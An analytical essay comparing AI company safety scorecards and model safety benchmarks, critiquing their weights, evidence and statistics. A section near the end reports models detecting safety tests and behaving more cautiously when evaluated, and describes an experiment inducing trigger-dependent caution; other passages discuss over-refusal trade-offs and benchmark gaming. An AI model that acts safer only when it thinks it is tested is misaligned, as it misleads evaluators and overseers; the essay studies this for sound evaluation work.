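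Another indicator, which is harder to defend, records whether a company has endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the institute itself issued in October 2025. The letter calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human abilities until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive is the only company leader on the list who signed it. The press release for the Winter 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), drew attention to the signature.

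Even someone who supports the ban can object to the indicator, because it measures agreement with the institute's policy. A company can sign a letter without changing anything it does, and another could take safety seriously but believe that such a ban would fail. The institute doesn't hide that the letter is its own, but the overall score doesn't show how much the endorsement affected it.

These two indicators may have put Z.ai in fifth place, ahead of Alibaba. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the letter, while Alibaba did neither. Z.ai's overall lead of 0.01 is equivalent to 0.06 points in a single domain. One of the seven reviewers could have produced most or all of that lead by grading Z.ai slightly higher for Information Sharing because of the survey or the signature. Nobody outside the institute can check this without the individual grades.

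### What companies choose to reveal

The institute lists the index's dependence on public information among its main limitations. The institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. It often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that merely says little about them. It can learn almost nothing about some important things, such as how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft.

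One indicator tracks whether companies have put their safety frameworks into practice. The sheet lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", with Anthropic's own survey response as the source. Thaddeus could compare Columbia's claims about class sizes with a course directory, but outsiders have nothing similar for most of what happens inside an AI company. There is no evidence that any AI company gave the institute false information.

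Disclosure doesn't always help a company's grade. Only OpenAI disclosed when its outside tests took place relative to its internal use of a model, and it said the tests had finished only after broad internal use had begun. The institute now lists this among the things OpenAI should fix. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they didn't say. If admissions like this hurt a company's grade more than silence does, companies will learn to tell the institute less in its survey.

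Mistral, by contrast, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the company argues its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on the power of a few companies. One indicator does cover whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by further training, and this is very hard to stop once the model is public. But the Winter 2025 edition also counted releasing a model's weights as support for outside safety research, though two reviewers questioned whether it should. Releasing weights could therefore help a company in one domain and hurt it in another. Mistral's objection also doesn't explain its F grades for Safety Frameworks and Governance, since a company with open models can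 still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy.

### Do reputations influence the reviewers?

Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and most of them come from universities and nonprofits. That addresses financial conflicts but not shared beliefs, which probably affect the general level of the grades more than the order of the companies. A panel that worried less about losing control of AI might give every company a higher grade for Existential Safety and still put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Mistral.

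Reputation could affect how the companies rank. The reviewers know which company they are grading, and four of the seven have served since the first edition, so they have seen the earlier results. The instructions for the first edition encouraged reviewers to add their own insights to the evidence. This makes good use of their expertise, but it also lets their general impression of a company influence its grade. A reviewer who thinks of Anthropic as the careful company may read a vague passage in its documents more generously than the same passage from xAI.

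Anthropic has come first in all four editions, and its last three scores are within 0.03 of each other. In the Winter 2025 edition it had the best score in every domain. Anthropic would get these results if it really had the best practices, but also if its reputation influenced every grade. Reputation can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers have changed their minds about other companies and have criticised Anthropic's military work.

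No one has tested for such an effect. The institute could do so by giving one group of reviewers short passages from safety frameworks or whistleblowing policies with the company names removed, and another group the same passages with the names left in. The passages would have to be short because an expert would recognise most of the full evidence even without names. If Anthropic's passages scored higher with its name than without it, and xAI's scored lower, that would be good evidence of a reputation effect. The test would need more than seven reviewers, but they wouldn't have to be the index's own.

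### The case for giving grades

The institute has a reasonable answer to some of these objections. It lets reviewers weight the indicators because a missing safeguard can matter more in one company than in another, and a fixed formula can't account for that. It admits that this freedom conflicts with consistency. A company also finds it harder to game a grade when it doesn't know the weights. Unlike a compiler that publishes only a total, the institute publishes the evidence for every indicator, with links, so readers who distrust the grades can still use it. That evidence fills more than 80 pages in the latest edition and may be more useful than the scores.

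The main argument for the index is that grades encourage companies to improve. When the index started, the Future of Life Institute reported that its president, Max Tegmark, wanted "to give the public a clear picture" of where the companies stood. In 2026 he told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half of them had answered it, after little interest at first. Participation rose sharply, from two of six companies giving substantial answers in 2024 to five of eight in Winter 2025, then levelled off at five of nine in Summer 2026.

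Some changes went further than answering the survey, which doesn't make a model safer. In the Winter 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only company with a public whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had said it would publish one, and it had done so by the following summer. Employees can use such a policy and outsiders can criticise it, so this was an improvement even if Anthropic published it to improve its grade. The index may not have been the cause, since new laws in California and Europe were pushing companies in the same direction.

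The Future of Life Institute also gives every company a list of ways to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Much of the advice is to do things that are worthwhile in themselves, such as setting measurable limits on risk or letting independent auditors check compliance. In a ranking that is easy to game, such a list would encourage gaming. Signing a pledge is easier than following this advice, and the reviewers gave a little credit for it to companies without a safety framework, though one reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic".

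## Other company scorecards and how far they agree

The AI Safety Index is only one attempt to rank AI companies by how seriously they take safety. If scorecards from different groups rank the companies in the same order, that is some reason to trust the order. If the orders differ, the scorecards may be measuring different things, or at least one may be wrong.

### Written promises and judgement calls

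The nonprofit SaferAI looks only at companies' published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was. The criteria fall under four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

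Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and the median was 18%. The standard is deliberately demanding. A company that matched the highest score given to any framework on each criterion would still get only 54% overall.

Anthropic's first place depends on governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. Without that dimension, OpenAI would lead by 32.7% to 29.3%. A geometric mean of all four dimensions also puts OpenAI ahead, by 33.0% to 32.4%.

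The study scores what companies promise, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Firm promises make it easier to hold a company to its word, but the scores don't measure what companies do. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Other companies may do more than they promise.

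SaferAI helped G42, the company in third place, write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and they publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. G42 could score highly without any favouritism, because a company that takes SaferAI's advice will probably cover what SaferAI looks for. A university that buys advice about the QS indicators has the same advantage.

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who scored seven companies on what they were doing to avert extreme risks. It covers research, planning and security as well as written policies. He weights criteria by their importance for safety and by how much they reveal about a company, and calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls".

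When Stein-Perlman announced the current version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers". A reader asked why the site displayed so many of them, and he replied that they were much better than nothing. Another asked what a score of 37% meant, a fair question about any of these scorecards. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it is now well out of date.

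### Two yes-or-no checklists

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, which is related to safety but not the same thing. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked 13 companies against 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Some indicators concern safety, such as whether a company publishes its risk evaluations, while others concern training data, water use or the cost of building the model. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

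The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has got worse, but they kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same after 2024 and deliberately made some of the others harder. For example, a company used to earn a point for loosely describing what its model can do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Some companies did become less open. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Scores on the nine unchanged indicators would be a better guide to the trend, though a limited one because there are so few of them.

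The scores also reflect how much effort companies put into the index. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports in 2025, and the researchers had to compile the other six. After companies saw their first scores, they clarified or added to their disclosures, and the average rose by almost ten points. Mistral, which had written a report in 2024 but didn't in 2025, lost 37 points.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that, among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI led in 2023 and came last in 2025. The method changed so much between editions that their fall in rank is little evidence of how much either company changed. A comparison within the 2025 edition is more reliable. Anthropic earned a point on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI did, so it would stay ahead of OpenAI under nearly any choice of weights.

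*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar checklist to test whether companies kept the commitments they began making in 2023. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 53%.

Every indicator counts equally, so commitments with more indicators carry more weight. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the score, while encouraging outsiders to report flaws has two and makes up 7%. Companies also get full marks for a commitment that doesn't apply to them. Anthropic's models don't produce images or audio, but the company earned all four points for watermarking them. Without those indicators, Anthropic would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%, level with Google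 rather than three percentage points ahead.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right. Eleven companies scored zero and three got the top score of 66.7%, so an average of 22.9% would require the other two to average 83%, which is more than the top score. A company can score zero here and still have good security, since there are good reasons not to publish the details.

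Yes-or-no indicators also require judgement. The two people scoring each company initially agreed on 89% of the transparency indicators but only 76% of those for the White House commitments, partly because the commitments were vague. Meta got a point for "protecting children" because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

### How closely the rankings match

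The table shows how five companies rank relative to one another. The AI Lab Watch ranking uses a plain average of six category scores. Five are from September 2025, and Stein-Perlman (2025) had published the sixth, for planning, by July.

| Scorecard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's framework study | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| AI Lab Watch | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
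| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| White House commitments | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | – |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two of these orders match:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a company's two ranks and $n$ is the number of companies. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0 on average.

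The framework study has a correlation of 0.70 with each of the next three scorecards in the table. The AI Safety Index has a correlation of 0.80 with both AI Lab Watch and the transparency index. AI Lab Watch and the transparency index match each other exactly, although the first is about extreme risks and the second is about disclosure.

These correlations are weak evidence because they cover only five companies. Five companies can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those orders would have a correlation of at least 0.70 with the framework study, so a random order would do this well about 12% of the time. Much of the agreement is also about which companies come first and last. Without Anthropic and xAI, the correlation between the framework study and AI Lab Watch drops from 0.70 to −0.5.

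The framework study and the White House study have eight companies in common, and their results for those companies have a correlation of 0.86. Chance would produce such a close match less than 1% of the time. But Nvidia and Cohere are at the bottom of both lists, and without them the correlation falls to 0.66.

The White House study and the transparency index disagree, although they share two authors and a similar method. Across the six companies they both cover, the correlation between their scores is −0.26. Most of the disagreement is about IBM, which ranks first of the six for transparency and last for keeping its commitments. Without IBM, the correlation is 0.31. The transparency index gives 34 of its 100 points for openness about the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. The White House commitments barely mention these, so IBM can be extremely open about them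 and still score poorly on the commitments.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

The scorecards differ most clearly on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and DeepMind 20%. They report AI Lab Watch's scores as 5% for Meta and 20% for DeepMind. The AI Safety Index has also put DeepMind well ahead of Meta in every edition.

A lead of one point doesn't mean that SaferAI found Meta's framework better in any useful sense. The scores by dimension are these:

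| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 12% |

DeepMind would have the higher score if risk treatment had a third of the weight instead of a quarter and the other dimensions shared the rest equally. The disagreement to explain is therefore that SaferAI rated the two companies about equal, while the other scorecards showed a large gap.

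Stelling and colleagues say the scorecards measure different things. Theirs counts only explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and includes more detailed promises about monitoring models after release, while DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other scorecards also give credit for things outside the frameworks, such as safety research.

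This fits AI Lab Watch well. DeepMind scored 52% for research and 26% for planning, while Meta scored 25% and 0%. Those two categories account for 58% of the gap between the companies' plain averages. Another quarter comes from testing models for dangerous capabilities and preparing to check how they behave when the stakes are high.

Differences in what the scorecards measure are a weaker explanation for the AI Safety Index's results. One of the index's six domains covers only safety frameworks and uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators. If different measures were the only reason the scorecards disagreed, Meta and DeepMind should have received similar grades in that domain. But in Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+.

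The reviewers may have put DeepMind far ahead because they gave the most weight to risk treatment, where it is stronger. They could also consider whether a safeguard would work, while SaferAI's criteria mostly cover whether the framework describes one. Or their opinion of DeepMind's research may have made them more generous about its framework. We can't tell from the published grades which of these explanations is right, but a small experiment might help. A few of the reviewers could score both frameworks against the 65 criteria, using SaferAI's weights. If they still put DeepMind far ahead, different weights can't be the reason.

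By Summer 2026 the gap in that domain had shrunk to one step, with a C for DeepMind and a C- for Meta. This is closer to SaferAI's result, but both companies had changed their frameworks in the meantime, so it doesn't show who was right in 2025.

### Scorecards that share evidence

Agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence that they are right if they rely on the same work. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the institute's Safety Frameworks domain, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading. For its Existential Safety domain, the institute used AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research and added newer papers. If SaferAI overlooked a commitment in a company's framework, the institute's reviewers could easily have missed it too, and both scorecards would contain the same mistake.

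Disagreement between the two scorecards is more informative because the institute's reviewers had SaferAI's indicators and could draw on its evidence. They still judged Meta and DeepMind differently from SaferAI.

The direct borrowing doesn't seem to explain how closely the rankings match. Without the Safety Frameworks domain, the five companies in the table keep their order in the Winter 2025 index, so the correlation with the framework study is still 0.70. Dropping Existential Safety doesn't change their order either, and the correlation with AI Lab Watch stays at 0.80.

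A more likely problem is that all these scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish, so scorers find more on companies that publish more. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, counted model cards and research papers. It later rated only frameworks, partly because the wider search could favour larger companies. Five scorecards put Anthropic and OpenAI above Meta, but that agreement may partly reflect which companies are well documented.

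### An index of countries with a published audit

Comparing scorecards tests a ranking's robustness only indirectly, but compilers can test it directly by recomputing their own results. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) did this in *Global Index on Responsible AI* for an index that ranks 135 countries on how responsibly they govern AI.

Government policy makes up 60% of a country's score, civil society's involvement 10%, and background conditions such as the rule of law 30%. These weights date from the first edition, when members of the core team divided 100 points among the parts of the index. The compilers then deduct part of the score if the government uses AI systems that they consider an unacceptable risk. The deduction is 4% of the score for one such system and 10% for four or more.

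The audit used an adapted version of a tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to recompute the ranking in 47 ways, with different scales, weights and formulas. Even among the methods closest to the original, about a third of the countries moved by more than ten places. Removing a single indicator made far less difference. Removing the most influential one, the share of energy from low-carbon sources, moved all the countries by a combined total of only 34 places.

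Equal weights strongly affected a few countries, because they cut government policy's weight from 60% to 33% and raised civil society's from 10% to 33%. Geometric averaging changed the ranking most, especially when combined with equal weights, because many countries have zeros on some indicators and others do well in one part of the index and badly in another.

The audit used a softened geometric mean, adding 50 to each part of the score before multiplying and subtracting 50 afterwards. A country with 80 for policy, 0 for civil society and 40 for background conditions has a weighted mean of 60 and an ordinary geometric mean of 0, but the softened version gives it 56. If even this mild penalty for uneven scores changes countries' ranks a lot, many of the ranks must depend on letting strong areas make up for weak ones.

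Adeleke and colleagues publish a range of ranks for every country, which would be just as useful for companies. Norway is first throughout its range, China is 42nd with a range from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa is 77th with a range from 48th to 79th. The ranges come from 15 models, which include equal weights but all use arithmetic rather than geometric means, and they omit each country's highest and lowest ranks. They therefore understate how far the ranks can move.

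The index's compilers argue that this sensitivity "should not be perceived as a weakness". They gave civil society a low weight partly because the data on it are less comparable between countries, and they hope to raise the weight as the data improve. They also think compensation suits a field where many governments have only just started, because it gives countries credit for what they have done so far.

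Giving poor data less weight is reasonable, but a reader who sees a 10% weight can't tell whether the compilers think civil society is unimportant or just hard to measure. The argument about new fields is a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean for the main score, but not a good reason to leave the geometric mean out of the ranges. The ranges are supposed to reflect reasonable disagreement, and people can reasonably disagree about whether good policies make up for an absent civil society. The compilers do report in the text that geometric averaging changes the ranking most, so a careful reader will know.

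An audit of the AI Safety Index might also have to handle scores of zero, since six of the nine companies it graded got an F for Existential Safety in Summer 2026.

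## Safety scores for models: the Artificial Analysis Safety Index and other test averages

Company scorecards depend heavily on what the companies publish. Testing the models themselves avoids that problem, because a tester can send every model the same requests and tally the responses. Artificial Analysis does this in its Safety Index, which it launched on December 1, 2026, with a leaderboard of 56 models.

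### How much should refusals count?

The Safety Index combines five evaluations. Four are the firm's versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the firm's own test of whether a model still refuses when a request uses common tricks to get around safeguards.

The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, so a model that refuses every request that mentions explosives loses points. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the harms are so serious.

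The size of that weight can decide which model comes first. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If refusals have a weight of $w$, the scores are

$$A = 99w + 60(1-w) = 60 + 39w, \qquad B = 90w + 95(1-w) = 95 - 5w$$

The two are equal when $w$ is 35/44, or 79.5%.

| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B | Ranked first |
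|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.5 | 92.5 | B |
| 70% | 87.3 | 91.5 | B |
| 80% | 91.2 | 91.0 | A |
| 90% | 95.1 | 90.5 | A |

A weight of 80% means that one more point of refusals offsets a loss of four points of helpfulness. That weighting might suit an app for teenagers but not a chemistry teacher, because model A would refuse two in five of the teacher's reasonable questions.

Unlike the indicators in the Shanghai ranking, scores for refusing harmful requests and scores for answering harmless ones are negatively correlated. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks for *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on the hard version of OR-Bench, which tests whether they answer harmless ones. The correlations were between −0.67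 and −0.77.

By the dean's arithmetic, a trade-off this strong can mean that models that answer more harmless questions tend to rank lower. Suppose the two rates vary equally from model to model and have a correlation of −0.7, and that refusals get 70% of the weight. Refusals then have an $R^2$ of 0.84 with the total, while helpfulness has an $R^2$ of only 0.13 and a negative correlation with it. With that correlation between the rates, this happens whenever refusals carry more than about 59% of the weight. A developer can still raise its model's score by making it answer more harmless questions, if the model refuses as many harmful ones as before. The trade-off may also be weaker among the leading models, since the 192 included many small ones. But a reader who wants a helpful model should look at the two rates separately.

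### What the index tests, and who helped to choose it

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, so the results include any filters that a developer runs around its model. It runs open-weight models itself, without separate safety filters. The leaderboard therefore ranks whole services alongside models alone, which makes their scores harder to compare fairly.

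The firm does this to simulate a motivated attacker, who can download an open model and leave out the filters. That is a fair way to compare what attackers could do. But the index is also supposed to help people choose a model, and a business that adopts an open model can add a filter. If the model refuses 80% of harmful requests and the filter catches half of the rest, together they stop 90%, but the model's refusal score is still 80%. The 80% may even overstate the protection against an attacker, who can also retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing. A proprietary model's score can become outdated, because its developer can change the filters at any time without releasing a new model.

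The index covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It plans to add more nuanced harms later. Starting with requests that almost everyone condemns makes the scoring harder to dispute. But these are also the requests developers already have most reason to block, so scores could bunch near the top quite soon.

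The launch article mentions recent incidents in which models caused harmful side effects while pursuing their assigned goals. The index would not detect this, because it measures how models respond to harmful requests, and a model can cause harm while carrying out an innocent one. Artificial Analysis plans to cover malicious tool calls, where a model misuses the software it controls, in a future version.

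The index draws on a list of risks that NVIDIA and Microsoft helped to develop, with support from 24 other organisations. These partners identified the harms of most concern. They know what businesses worry about, but members of the public might have ranked manipulation or sycophancy higher. Some partners, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and AI21, make their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not partners.

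One partner, Scale AI, also created FORTRESS, one of the five tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate Cyber Index that relies partly on tests contributed by partners, and NVIDIA is a partner there too. An organisation that writes a test knows all the questions, which is an advantage if it also has a model in the ranking. This does not show that Artificial Analysis favoured anyone, but readers could judge that more easily if it published which partners pay it, which ones supplied test items, and how the ranking changes without those items.

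### What happens when most models pass

HELM Safety shows how such an average can become outdated. Stanford CRFM launched it in 2024 with 24 prominent models and five benchmarks. Developers and benchmark authors had published full results for only 17 of the 120 combinations, and HELM Safety covered all 120. It reports a single normalised mean across benchmarks that range from 100 prompts to more than 58,000 questions.

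By June 2026 the table covered 81 models, and most of the tests had become too easy. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found that models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the items in three of the four datasets on refusing harmful requests. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, still separated the models well.

Saturated tests keep their weight in an average but lose most of their influence on the ranking. Suppose an average gives equal weight to five uncorrelated tests, three with a standard deviation of 2 points across models and two with a standard deviation of 15. The last two account for 97% of the variance in the average, so they largely determine the ranking even though the average appears to summarize all five.

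The HarmBench finding seems to conflict with the Stanford AIMS Lab page, which marks the test as saturated based on the same 81 models, but both may be right. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if two AI judges both gave it a perfect score, and the best models could still have very similar scores when the average across old and new models is 67%.

They also tested whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of passes and fails. They hid a fifth of the responses and checked how well different versions of the method predicted them. The best version with one ability per model had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer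 scenario, and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258.

The copyright items, which make up a quarter of the test, fit least well with the rest. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric probably depends mostly on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with whether it would help someone build a weapon. Even without these items, two abilities still predicted the responses slightly better than one.

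Combining the three kinds of request can also distort comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability, the two groups differed on 13 of the 398 items, but they differed on one when matched separately for each kind of request. Separate matching can hide real differences, so this result doesn't show that the developers' models behave alike.

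Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI test data often look quite different from the human test data the standard methods were made for. A school exam may have thousands of test-takers, while this study had 81 models, many from the same developers. The number of abilities is therefore uncertain. But the case against treating HarmBench as a measure of one thing doesn't depend on that number, because copying lyrics and helping with a weapon are different kinds of failure.

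Other averages differ from HELM Safety in how they combine results:

- The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a dashboard with separate leaderboards for text, vision and risk. As CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains, its Risk Index averages six tests of high-risk behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The centre runs all the tests itself.
- AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, covers twelve types of hazard. It converts the rate of unacceptable replies into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing a model with reference models. Most of its prompts are secret.
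- The EuroSafeAI Alignment Index assigns letter grades to averages out of 100. In the table in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, the models ranked third to fifth all have 100 on one of the dimensions, so it can't affect their order. The model in 17th place has only 68 on the same dimension, so it still matters lower down.

The EuroSafeAI table shows that whether a test is saturated depends on which models are being compared. A test that no longer separates the leading models can still show whether a cheap model meets a basic standard.

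### Do safety tests measure capability?

A 2024 audit by Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety found that many safety benchmarks track general capability. The audit made "safetywashing" a common worry and influenced later work. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines whether academic papers misrepresent what AI can do, names the audit as the study closest to its own in method.

Later tests suggest that the finding holds for some kinds of safety benchmark but not for others. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure and compared their rankings of the models. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Tests of refusal and over-refusal (turning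 away harmless requests) were notable exceptions. Those two were strongly negatively correlated with each other, as in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

HELM Safety tests for discrimination with BBQ, one of the doubtful benchmarks. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests (a difference of 0.15 in average correlation). Since three of HELM Safety's other datasets are nearly saturated, much of the difference between models' average scores may come from BBQ and from a HarmBench score that mixes several behaviours.

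Desai and colleagues also found that tests sometimes agree because they share a scoring method. A shared format, such as multiple choice or an AI judge, predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked models better than a shared concept did. An average of five tests with AI judges may therefore reflect which answers such judges tend to score highly, as well as how safe the models are.

Even on one benchmark, a score's correlation with capability can depend on its formula. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied tests for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU,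 a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that models correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16.

The F1 score also rewards a useless strategy. Just over half of the records (52.7%) are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690$$

This beats five of the 21 models, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe records, would give the program 0.5, the same as guessing. The people who compile an index could easily run this kind of check on every test before including it.

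A model could score well on another agent test, AgentHarm, by being incompetent. Wang and colleagues calculated safety on it as the share of each harmful task that a model failed to complete, whether or not the model had refused. Among the 18 models they compared, Llama-3.1-8B scored highest (0.89), and it is a small model with one of the lowest scores on a difficult science test. The safety score can't show whether it refused more often than the others or failed more often at tasks it attempted.

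Their results also show that small samples can mislead. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but it was 0.02 across 18 models.

The refusal part of the Safety Index is therefore less open to the charge of safetywashing than many older tests, but the part about harmless requests may be more open to it. Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, analysed WildJailbreak, a benchmark that also mixes harmful and harmless prompts. Results on the harmful prompts were associated more with safety, while results on the harmless ones were associated more with general reasoning. That makes sense, because a model needs some understanding to see that an alarming question is innocent. Artificial Analysis publishes charts of both its Safety Index and its refusal rate against its index of general capability, so readers can check whether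 either is linked to capability.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, whereas a paper collects the same citations whether or not anyone is compiling a ranking. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report by The Decoder listed on the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. A model that behaves more safely in tests than in ordinary use will look safer than it is. Running every model under the same conditions doesn't solve this, because some models may be better than others at detecting a test.

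Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for signs of such behaviour in the answers themselves. They told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied only to the type of harm on which the model usually did worst, or only when a certain phrase appeared. This produced unlikely patterns, such as failing requests that most models refuse while passing requests that few refuse. A statistic for unusual patterns flagged at least 80% of these cases, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

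A model that is equally cautious on every item produces a pattern like that of a simply stricter model, so a tester can notice the change only by comparing the result with earlier ones. The models in the experiment were also following instructions, and a model that recognises tests by itself may behave less conspicuously. Like the tests for citation stacking, the statistic is useful for choosing what to investigate, but a normal result doesn't show that a model behaves the same way in ordinary use.

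A tester could check this more directly by disguising the test. The tester could take real conversations, with the users' permission, edit them just enough to make a request harmful, and compare the model's refusal rate with its rate on the standard prompts. A much lower rate on the edited conversations would suggest that the standard score is too generous.

### Public and private questions

Safety tests can also be contaminated, a problem that citation data don't have. Once test questions are on the internet, developers can end up training their models on them, by accident or on purpose. Publishing a safety test can therefore ruin it, whereas open data make a university ranking easier to check.

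FORTRESS is a compromise between a public test and a private one. Scale AI wrote more than 1,010 adversarial prompts and published 500. Anyone can examine the public prompts, and Scale can compare a model's results on the two sets. If a model does much better on the public set, its training probably included those prompts or similar ones. But at refusal rates of around 90%, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly four percentage points between two sets of this size.

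Artificial Analysis has been relying more on private tests in its other indices. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that 60% of its Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability, now comes from tests with private questions or answers. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the private share of its Decision Index, which covers models that make routine decisions, from 25% to 45%. Four of the five evaluations in the Safety Index are public, so that index is easier to check but probably also easier to game.

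Keeping test questions secret protects a score only partly. To test a proprietary model through its developer's service, the tester has to send the questions to that developer, who could keep them. A developer can also train on similar questions. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), a paper by three researchers at AfterQuery, another partner in the Safety Index, describes a simulated online shop for testing agents. The researchers withheld the full test and released five practice tasks, some examples and the scoring code. They also trained a model on five tasks that were not in the test, and its average score on the test rose from 0.136 to 0.373. The model may have learned to run a shop, but someone who saw only the higher score couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to other work.

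With a private test, outsiders have to trust the compiler, so an independent auditor who can see the questions is worth paying for. The compiler can also publish questions once it retires them, which lets others check past scores without spoiling the current test.

Replacing questions also deals with saturation. Artificial Analysis dropped WildGuardTest, a safety test, from the Decision Index because too many models did well on it. But frequent changes make scores hard to compare over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* page lists version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index on September 4 and version 4.3 on September 7, and version 5 followed on October 27. With version 5, the gap between the leading models and the best open-weight ones grew from 3 points to 12. The new tests could account for most of that change, but a reader who compared scores across versions might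 conclude that open-weight models had suddenly fallen behind.

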